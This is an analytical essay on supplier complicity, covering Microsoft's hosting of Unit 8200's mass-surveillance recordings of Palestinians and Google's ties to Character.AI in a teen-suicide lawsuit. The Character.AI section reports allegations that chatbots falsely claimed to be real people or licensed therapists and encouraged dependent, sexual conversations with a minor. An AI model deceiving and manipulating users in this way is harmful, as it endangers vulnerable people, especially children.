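Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the company's headquarters. Microsoft engineers then helped the unit build a customised, separate area within Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The journalists relied on 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and on leaked Microsoft documents, one of which described daily contact with the unit.

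Unit 8200's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it regarded as suspects. With Azure, it reportedly began storing the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The leaked documents don't show how much of this belonged to the unit. The Guardian later put the calls at up to 8,000 terabytes, according to JTA, a Jewish news agency.

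Three intelligence sources told the journalists that the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza, and that the recordings were often a basis for arrests in the West Bank. One officer said that when the army lacked a good enough reason to arrest someone, it looked for an excuse in the recordings. Several sources also said the system had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. That benefit might justify listening to particular suspects, but recording a whole population is much harder to justify that way.

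If the account is accurate, Microsoft tailored its product to the unit's needs, which makes its position worse than that of a host selling ordinary storage. Microsoft denies knowing about the surveillance, and told the journalists that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that Nadella attended the meeting for only 10 minutes. An intelligence source said executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could work out the purpose because the unit told them it had run out of space for audio files. "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out," the source said. The Israeli military said Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft later found.

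Microsoft had warning months before the investigation appeared. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Azure was growing rapidly. The agency found that the military used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate phone calls and messages gathered through mass surveillance, according to a later AP report carried by SecurityWeek, *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*.

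Microsoft (2025) responded in May that its internal reviewers and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken the company's terms. Based on what it knew then, Microsoft believed it had kept its human rights commitments. It added that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on clouds run by other companies.

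The Guardian and its partners published their investigation on 6 August. Nine days later, Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants. On 25 September, 50 days after publication, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled a set of services, including some storage and AI services, for a unit of the defence ministry. He did not name the unit, but press reports identified it as Unit 8200.

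Nobody on the review had opened the ministry's files. The evidence came from Microsoft's own business records, including the ministry's storage use in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. This supports the idea that a host can investigate a customer without reading its content, but it also weakens the May statement. The recordings were on Microsoft's servers, not on machines it couldn't see, and many of the revealing records must already have existed. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft couldn't get without breaking its privacy promises. Perhaps the records made sense only in light of what those sources revealed. In that case, the company could have said in May that it didn't know how the unit was using Azure, and left out the reassurance about its commitments.

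Interviewing employees may also have been a poor way to find out. According to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy*, people familiar with an internal investigation said it examined "conflicting loyalties" between the company and the Israeli military among staff in Tel Aviv. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. A reviewer should not depend on people who would have to accuse their former comrades, though these ties don't show that any of the employees misled the reviewers.

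Microsoft had reason to investigate from February and good grounds to believe the allegations from 6 August, when they became precise and drew on the company's own documents. A few weeks of checking was reasonable for a customer of this size. But Microsoft could have paused the unit's AI services and stopped accepting new recordings within days, while leaving cybersecurity services running. If it did neither, it was probably contributing knowingly for part of the 50 days.

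### What the outside review led to

Microsoft announced the outcome on 4 June 2026 (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*). Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* repeats the factual findings from September. It adds that Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that it had used the disabled services in line with the terms.

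The company promised to check national security contracts more carefully before signing them, to review its policies when political conditions or the scope of a project change, and to train employees better. It has also given employees an anonymous channel for concerns about how customers use its technology.

The company's remaining promise, to re-examine how it oversees employees with security clearances from foreign governments, may matter most. An employee with a clearance may learn what a customer is doing and be forbidden to tell a manager. If everyone who understands a project is in that position, the company cannot act on what they know. It could reduce the problem by appointing a reviewer who has a clearance, doesn't work in sales, and has the authority to stop a project without revealing why.

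The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* criticises the summary because nobody examined the contents of the military data and because it omits the departures at Microsoft's Israeli branch. The company's privacy promise explains why nobody examined the data, but omitting the departures is harder to excuse. Ynet reports that the branch's chief, Alon Haimovich, left amid violations of the company's code of ethics in its dealings with Israeli security bodies, and that several other managers also left. JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties* cites a report that Microsoft put the branch under its French office during an internal investigation. Without knowing what the managers did, outsiders can't tell whether headquarters was deceived or failed to ask.

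None of the five improvements helps the people whose calls the unit stored. If Microsoft customised the system and should have known its purpose, it contributed to the surveillance in the UN Guiding Principles' sense and should help remedy the harm.

### What happened to the recordings

The unit apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands before Microsoft disabled anything. The move came within days of the August article, according to a Guardian report repeated by JTA. CBS News reported that, according to intelligence sources, the unit planned to transfer the recordings to Amazon Web Services, but this isn't evidence that Amazon accepted them. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon answered the Guardian's request for comment.

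In December 2025 the campaign group Eko complained about Microsoft to Ireland's data protection regulator, which supervises the company in the European Union. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties alleged that Microsoft helped the ministry remove the data in bulk and began investigating only afterwards, according to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025). Microsoft replied that customers own their data and that the ministry's choice to transfer it "in no way impeded our investigation", according to The Times of Israel's *Microsoft slapped with EU complaint over alleged storage of Israeli surveillance data*.

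That may be true, since the investigators used business records. But the recordings were also potential evidence for the people on them, and the transfer let the unit keep using the recordings. Microsoft's responsibility depends on what its staff did. If the unit copied its files with tools available to every customer, Microsoft only failed to stop it. If engineers raised limits or gave special help after reading the Guardian's allegations, they knowingly helped the surveillance continue.

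Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to another of the military's hundreds of Azure subscriptions. Hossam Nasr, an employee Microsoft dismissed after protests, called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but objected that it affected only a few services to one unit (SecurityWeek). In June 2026 Microsoft was still supplying the ministry with cloud services and AI, including translation. The company could answer the AP's question without revealing military secrets by saying whether it now monitors the ministry's other accounts for sudden growth in storage or transcription.

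A further complaint, made on 7 December 2026, shows why the other accounts matter. Joop's *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers* reports that two campaign groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to act over Al-Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to get travel permits for work, family visits or medical care. Permit holders have to send a selfie with their location to prove they have returned to the West Bank. Amnesty International examined a whistleblower's material and confirmed that important functions of the app run on Microsoft's Dutch cloud services. Microsoft has now been warned about a second use by the same government and has a specific reason to check it, though the complaint doesn't show that Unit 8200's recordings moved to another subscription.

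### Whether leaving matters if the customer can move

An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that Microsoft's decision caused "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. Other officials told Israeli newspapers that the unit had expected the decision and backed up its data. Officials have a reason to say this whether or not it is true, but the early transfer makes it plausible.

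The backups of the data Microsoft blocked may have been incomplete. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported in October 2026 on the American prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, whom prosecutors accuse of taking part in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. According to a document in the case, the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, has been unable to reach the original recordings of his calls since September 2025 because Microsoft blocked the cloud services that held them. The FBI has copies of six recordings, and the court hasn't ruled them inadmissible.

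But if the official was right and the unit lost nothing, Microsoft's decision ended its own part in the surveillance without preventing any of it. A host can bring about the same result by giving enough notice. Suppose the interior ministry makes 20 wrongful arrests a week with the host's help and needs four weeks to move to another host. Cutting it off at once prevents 80 arrests, two weeks' notice prevents 40, and four weeks' notice prevents none. The host stops taking part in all three cases, so a company that only wants to be able to say it has left may be content to give four weeks' notice, although the dissidents would much prefer an immediate cutoff.

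A host that leaves plays no part in the later arrests, so leaving matters even when it doesn't prevent them. If host B takes over, the people arrested have a complaint against B. Critics may object that avoiding involvement does nothing for the victims, but Microsoft was unlikely to protect anyone by staying either, because it couldn't see the recordings or control how officers used them.

Leaving can also have effects that the official's statement doesn't cover. The unit had spent years developing its system with help from Microsoft's engineers and had to rebuild it elsewhere. Other governments also learned that an American host might refuse them. Outsiders don't know how large these effects were.

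### What coordination between hosts would add

A customer that can move to another host in four weeks might need far longer if every host refused. If the interior ministry had to spend a year building its own data centre, cutting it off would prevent about 1,040 wrongful arrests instead of 80. By then, journalists or a new government might have stopped the programme.

Even without a joint refusal, a warning from one host can give another reason to question a customer. Suppose host A tells host B that it has cut off a customer for transcribing a population's telephone calls, and that the customer may try to move the recordings. Without the warning, B might have taken the transfer for an ordinary sale. Now it has to ask what the files are, and it can't plead ignorance if it accepts them anyway. In the Microsoft case, newspapers had already named Amazon as the planned destination, so Amazon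 had grounds to ask even if Microsoft told it nothing.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer that withdraws a dangerous model may lose business to less careful rivals, and they recommend a common approach across the industry. Cloud hosts also risk losing business to such rivals if they act against misuse.

If a few hosts privately agreed to refuse a customer, they might break competition law, and a wrongly accused customer could be left without a host. It seems safer for hosts to share facts from business records, such as a sudden purchase of transcription for millions of hours of calls, and for each to decide whether to refuse service after hearing from the customer. A law could require the same checks of every host, including those that refuse to join a voluntary scheme.

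Coordination would not have stopped a determined state permanently. One source told +972 Magazine that buying servers would have cost Unit 8200 much less than using Microsoft's. Others said that military servers alone could not hold so much data. Both may be right, since the unit could have bought more servers over time. Until then, it might have had to go back to storing only the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. Amazon might also have found it hard to take part, because its Nimbus contract reportedly forbids it from denying service to particular Israeli government bodies.

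### Private companies and state programmes

In *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, Yotam Berger (2025), a legal scholar who once clerked at Israel's Supreme Court, worries about companies that can switch off a state's intelligence programmes. He accepts that companies must refuse to help with oppressive surveillance, but thinks a company that stores a security agency's data must be extremely cautious before cutting the agency off. If companies do this often, agencies in many countries may stop relying on them, especially on foreign ones. He also asks where refusal would end, and whether Microsoft, if it objects to the surveillance itself, should also worry about officers who use Word or Windows.

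A host can answer the last worry fairly well by considering how much of the harmful task its service performs. Storing and translating millions of calls is a large part of mass surveillance, while Word on an officer's computer contributes very little. Some cases will fall in between, such as a database that lists people for questioning. If companies published clear policies beforehand, as Berger suggests, it would help with these cases and let an agency know the risk before it hands over its data.

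Elected governments, not companies, should normally decide how to protect the public, but Berger argues that the usual restraints on the state were weak in this case. Courts in many democracies defer to governments on national security, and Israel's courts have faced the same limits. He also doubts that Unit 8200's internal checks would work, because the unit had failed to foresee the 7 October attack and had a strong incentive to collect more intelligence. He concludes that an outsider has to restrain the state, and that the company supplying the infrastructure is one of the few that can.

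This argument is about how such institutions tend to behave, and it doesn't show that an Israeli court reviewed the programme and allowed it. The leaked documents offer some support for the argument. Israel's justice and finance ministries raised concerns in 2022 about storing intelligence abroad, but according to +972 Magazine, they were concerned that foreign lawsuits might force a host to hand over data or restrict its services. Most Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank also can't vote in Israeli elections, so the people on the recordings had little chance of voting the policy out.

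Even where courts are weak, a company may judge misuse badly, as Microsoft did only four months before it disabled the services. Berger suggests that American lawmakers consider whether their government should have a say in such decisions, though he warns that this could lead to hasty restrictions on companies. It would also let the government forbid a company to stop helping with surveillance the government supports. A better safeguard would be an independent panel that could review a suspension soon after it starts, hear the customer and order the company to restore the service if the evidence was poor.

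Two common criticisms of Microsoft, that its decision had little effect and that it overruled a state, also conflict. If the unit moved its data within days and lost no capability, the company hardly overruled the Israeli state. It withdrew its own help, as any supplier may. The concern about private vetoes is much stronger when no other supplier exists or when hosts act together, so coordination would need better safeguards than Microsoft's decision did.

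The recordings of al-Muhtadi's calls illustrate how a host could apply Berger's caution. Before disabling storage, the host could ask the customer to list the files that courts need, then keep those files under seal so that a judge could obtain them but the intelligence unit couldn't search them. This could also preserve evidence for Palestinians who want to sue. Because the host would keep some very private recordings for longer, the arrangement should cover only files connected with a named case and end when that case ends.

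## A full example: Google, Character.AI and a user's death

Character.AI is an app on which people talk to chatbots that play celebrities, fictional characters or roles such as a teacher. Its maker, Character Technologies, trained the language model and offered the app to the public, so it was both the model developer and the deployer. Sewell Setzer III began using the app in April 2023, when he was 14, and died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in a federal court in Florida (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*). Google didn't run the app but had several connections with the company.

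The *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida sets out her allegations. The defendants had asked for the suit to be dismissed, so Judge Anne Conway, like the court in the Cisco case, had to assume that the allegations were true. No court ever decided whether they were true.

### The alleged wrong

Garcia alleged that the company had designed the app in a way that was dangerous for children. The characters imitated human habits such as hesitating, and many insisted that they were real people when asked. Some claimed to be licensed therapists. The app didn't confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, and until August 2024 it was rated suitable for children of 12 and over. Her son allegedly became dependent on it within a couple of months, and some of his conversations with the characters were sexual. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025)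 also blamed chatbots that constantly validated children's emotions and encouraged long conversations.

If this is true, Character Technologies is the principal wrongdoer, because it exposed children to a product it knew, or should have known, was dangerous for them. Nobody alleges that it wanted a child to die, but a supplier can still be complicit in this kind of wrong if it knew about the danger and helped the company offer the product anyway.

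Whether the app contributed to the death is a separate question. Suicide usually has several causes, and a therapist who didn't know about the app had diagnosed the boy with anxiety and a mood disorder. If the app played no part, the company could still be to blame for putting him and other children at risk, but not for his death.

### Google's connections with the company

Google objected that five of Garcia's eight claims against it treated all the defendants as one. The judge allowed the grouping because each defendant could still tell what it was accused of. To divide the blame, though, we need to separate what Google did from what the others did.

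Google's first connection to Character.AI was through the research of Shazeer and De Freitas, Google engineers who developed LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to what such models write. Google allegedly encouraged the two men to stay and keep developing the technology, and they began working on their start-up before they left that November. Garcia alleged "on information and belief", meaning she believed it but couldn't yet prove it, that the model behind Character.AI was invented and first built at Google.

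In May 2023 Google also became the company's cloud host. It supplied graphics processors and TPUs, which are AI chips that Google designs, so it was a chip maker as well. In exchange it received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. On 2 August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a non-exclusive licence to its model. Google rehired both founders, hired several other key employees and gave up the note.

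Google has denied designing or managing the app or any part of it. It told the court that it had not made or distributed the app, and that Garcia had not identified any proprietary Google component in it. It also argued that investing in a company and selling it services doesn't amount to aiding a wrong.

The dates weaken some of Garcia's case. The licence came five months after the death, so it can't have contributed. She alleged that without Google's processors the app "wouldn't be a product", but the public had been using it for several months before the cloud deal, and her son had been using it for about a month. The app may still have needed the processors to run at the size it had reached by February 2024.

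### The order of 21 May 2025

Judge Conway let two kinds of claim against Google go ahead. One was that Google had made a component of a defective product. Under Florida law, the maker of a component can be liable if the component is defective and causes the harm, as when a faulty brake makes a car crash. The maker can also be liable if it substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design and the integration creates a defect that causes the harm, even if the component itself is sound. A brake maker might, for example, help fit a good car brake to a lorry that is too heavy for it.

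The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted that Google would not have supplied a component if the founders had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia had also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that its cloud services were necessary to build and maintain the app. The judge thought these allegations were enough to support the second route. She contrasted them with an earlier case in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn, and another court had not considered this substantial participation.

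This part of the order isn't very convincing. The alleged defect was that the characters acted like humans, and a rented processor has no effect on whether a character claims to be a real person. The seat maker also seems to have been more involved in designing the car than a cloud host is in designing an app. The component claim is much stronger if a model built at Google went into the product, because then Google supplied the allegedly defective part.

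Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, worries that the reasoning could make any developer strictly liable (liable without fault) for whatever other companies build with its model. The second route limits this risk, because a developer that publishes a model and never communicates with the companies using it hasn't participated in designing their products. The first route doesn't, because a defect in the model would be enough to make the developer liable.

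The other claim, aiding and abetting, required Garcia to allege that Character Technologies committed a wrong, that Google knew about it, and that Google gave substantial assistance. The law requires actual knowledge, so a supplier that carelessly overlooks warning signs isn't liable for aiding and abetting, although it might well be complicit under Lepora and Goodin's test.

The judge found it plausible that Google had this knowledge. Its employees had studied the dangers of LaMDA, and Character.AI was allegedly built on LaMDA, so Google could have known that Character.AI was dangerous too. On the question of whether Google had assisted, she distinguished the case from *Taamneh* because Google's cloud services weren't open to everyone and were "catered to fit Character Technologies' specific needs".

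The inference about knowledge has several gaps. Goldman points out that Google or Character Technologies may have dealt with the employees' concerns after 2021, and that evidence of this could have changed the result later in the case. The people who studied LaMDA may never have spoken to the people who sold the cloud services two years later. A worry that users will read too much into a chatbot's words is also very different from a warning about children and suicide.

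In March 2023 Google released Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, at first only to adults. Google had evidently decided that the technology was safe enough for adults to use with precautions. But if its cloud staff knew two months later that a customer was offering similar technology to 12-year-olds, they had good reason to ask how the customer protected those children.

### Whether Google was only a cloud host

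In June 2025 two technology trade associations, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), supported Google's request for an immediate appeal. They objected that the court had treated ordinary cloud service as culpable participation in a wrong. They read "catered" to mean only that Character Technologies had chosen and configured tools from Google's public range, as any business customer does. They argued that if this is enough for liability, companies such as Microsoft, which hosts other firms' software, and Stripe, which processes their payments, could also be liable for what their customers do.

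They are right that supplying a customer with more processors, or a particular mix of them, only fits the service to the customer's size and doesn't tailor it to a wrong. Garcia's case would have been much stronger if Google's engineers had helped make the characters seem human or keep children talking to them.

But the objection leaves out Google's connections beyond cloud hosting. We can see how much they matter by removing them one at a time.

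The licence does not add to Google's blame for this death. However, Garcia alleged that the founders set up the company to get round Google's safety rules and protect Google's brand, then returned to Google and left behind "a shell of a company". If Google planned this from the start, the licence would help to prove it.

The convertible note gave Google a stake in the app's growth, and perhaps more information about the business and more influence over it. A host paid only in money would be slightly less to blame if it ignored the danger, but it would have supplied the same processors.

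Removing the early research makes the biggest difference. Google then has no reports about LaMDA, no record of refusing to release it, and no model for the founders to take with them. The component claim fails because Google supplied only rented computing, and the claim for aiding and abetting fails because there is no evidence of knowledge. Unless it learned that the app was harming children, a host in that position would hardly be complicit, and NetChoice and Chamber of Progress would be right.

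Suppose Google did the research but never sold the company cloud services. It would know about the danger, but it could have contributed only the model. If the founders built a new model from published papers, Google would be a former employer whose staff later did something it had refused to do. It wouldn't be complicit, because a company has no general duty to stop its former engineers from competing with it.

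So the case against Google depends on combining two connections that are each fairly innocent alone. Google allegedly knew of the danger from the research, and the cloud contract let it help Character.AI and set conditions, such as requiring age checks before it supplied the processors. Most hosts have never studied the dangers of their customers' products, so a ruling that relied on this combination would not have threatened them. The order would have been easier to defend if it had put less weight on "catered" services and more on what Google knew.

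The judge refused to allow an immediate appeal in July 2025. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) reports that she refused because the case would continue even if the companies won the appeal.

### How the suit ended

A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character Technologies, both founders and Google. CNN's Clare Duffy reports that the defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes the agreement as "in principle". JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or ask to reopen the case.

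The terms weren't available when the settlement was announced, so outsiders couldn't tell who was paying what. Even if Google paid most of it, that wouldn't show it was most to blame. A rich defendant may settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, and Character Technologies may have had little money to contribute.

### The deployer that cannot pay

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had assets of between $50 million and $100 million, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), and debts of more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company told the court that legal costs had contributed to the bankruptcy but that the business was unsustainable even without them, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy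 Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026).

Character.AI had spent most of the money on computing. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites the chief executive as saying that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. In the first eight months of 2026 it spent $56.1 million on computing, almost three times what it spent on its employees. These figures show how a deployer can harm people while most of its money goes to its suppliers, leaving little for anyone who later wins a claim. Google's share of the spending isn't given.

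In December 2026 Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the app with a bid worth over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026), of which $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Both deals needed the bankruptcy court's approval. The cash from the bid and Disney's payment would total about $44.7 million, which may not cover even Character.AI's existing debts.

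Families with unpaid claims probably can't sue the buyer. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. The families would then have to share the sale proceeds with the other creditors or look for another company to sue. Garcia settled nine months before the bankruptcy, so this matters mainly to people with later claims.

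Suppose a court awards a family $10 million and finds a bankrupt deployer 80 per cent at fault and its cloud host 20 per cent. The bankruptcy pays creditors 30 cents in the dollar. If each company owes only its own share, the family gets $2.4 million of the deployer's $8 million and $2 million from the host, and loses the other $5.6 million. Under the older rule of *joint and several liability*, the family can recover the whole award from any party at fault. The host would then pay the remaining $7.6 million, nearly four times its own share, because the deployer is bankrupt.

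Florida has largely abandoned the older rule for negligence and defective products, so the loss there would usually fall on the family. This seems wrong if the host knew about the danger and carried on, because the family did nothing to deserve the loss, while the host helped to cause the harm and could have protected itself by refusing. A host that was only slightly careless has a better objection to covering the loss, since hosts that feared such bills might turn away harmless small companies. A reasonable compromise would make suppliers cover the shortfall only if they knew about the danger, and require companies that offer companion chatbots to children to carry insurance.

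Under this rule, Google should cover a shortfall only if Garcia's allegations about its knowledge are true. The $2.7 billion licence might be another reason for Google to pay. The deal moved the founders and other key staff to Google, and two years later Character.AI had less than 4 per cent of that sum in assets. Buying a licence and hiring engineers isn't wrong in itself, but if Google knew by August 2024 that families were likely to bring claims, it should have considered whether Character.AI would have enough money left to pay them.

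### Ranking the parties

On the alleged facts, Character Technologies and its founders are the most to blame. They decided how the characters behaved and offered the app to children without checking their ages. The founders had both worked on LaMDA and knew why Google wouldn't release it, so they had at least as much warning as Google. There is little point in ranking the founders' blame against the company's, because the founders allegedly wrote much of the model and directed the company's work. Their later jobs don't reduce their blame for what they did at Character Technologies. Shazeer has since moved from Google to OpenAI, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

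Google comes second. It allegedly knew about the danger and supplied the processors anyway, with a financial interest in the app's success. But Garcia's most specific allegations about design, such as the lack of age checks, concern decisions that Character Technologies was in the best position to make. Under the blame formula, Google would score high on responsibility and lower on contribution.

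Any outside company that made the graphics processors bears much less responsibility than Google, as does Apple, whose app store also carried Character.AI. Garcia didn't sue Apple, and the court's account of her allegations doesn't suggest that either company knew what Google allegedly knew. The new owner bears no blame for a death that happened before it bought the app, but it will have a duty to protect its users. Character Technologies says it won't transfer the accounts of users under 18.

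Several facts could change this ranking.

| Fact to establish | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|
| The founders built the model from published research | Google supplied no component and falls towards the position of an ordinary host |
| Google let the founders take its model or code | Google moves closer to Character Technologies |
| Google's engineers worked on how the characters behaved | Google moves closer still, because it tailored its help to the alleged defect |
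| Google backed the start-up in order to avoid its own safety rules | Google becomes a co-principal and ranks level with the founders |
| Nobody involved in the cloud deal knew about the LaMDA warnings or the young users | Google is at most careless, for failing to pass the warnings on |
| Character Technologies had taken reasonable steps to protect children by February 2024 | All the parties are less to blame |
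| The app did not contribute to the death | Nobody in the supply chain is to blame for the death, though some may be for the risk to children |

The origin of the model matters most, because both claims against Google relied on it. If the founders built the model from scratch, the LaMDA reports were about a different product and are much weaker evidence of what Google knew about Character.AI. Comparing the two companies' early code and training records could probably settle where the model came from. The next most important question is what the cloud staff knew, and their emails from the months around May 2023 would be the best evidence.

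Character Technologies' later changes are weaker evidence. Egypt Independent reports that after the lawsuits, the company added messages directing users to mental health resources and stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. These changes show that the company could restrict children's use without closing the app, though they aren't an admission of guilt. It would therefore need a good explanation for not having done so before February 2024.
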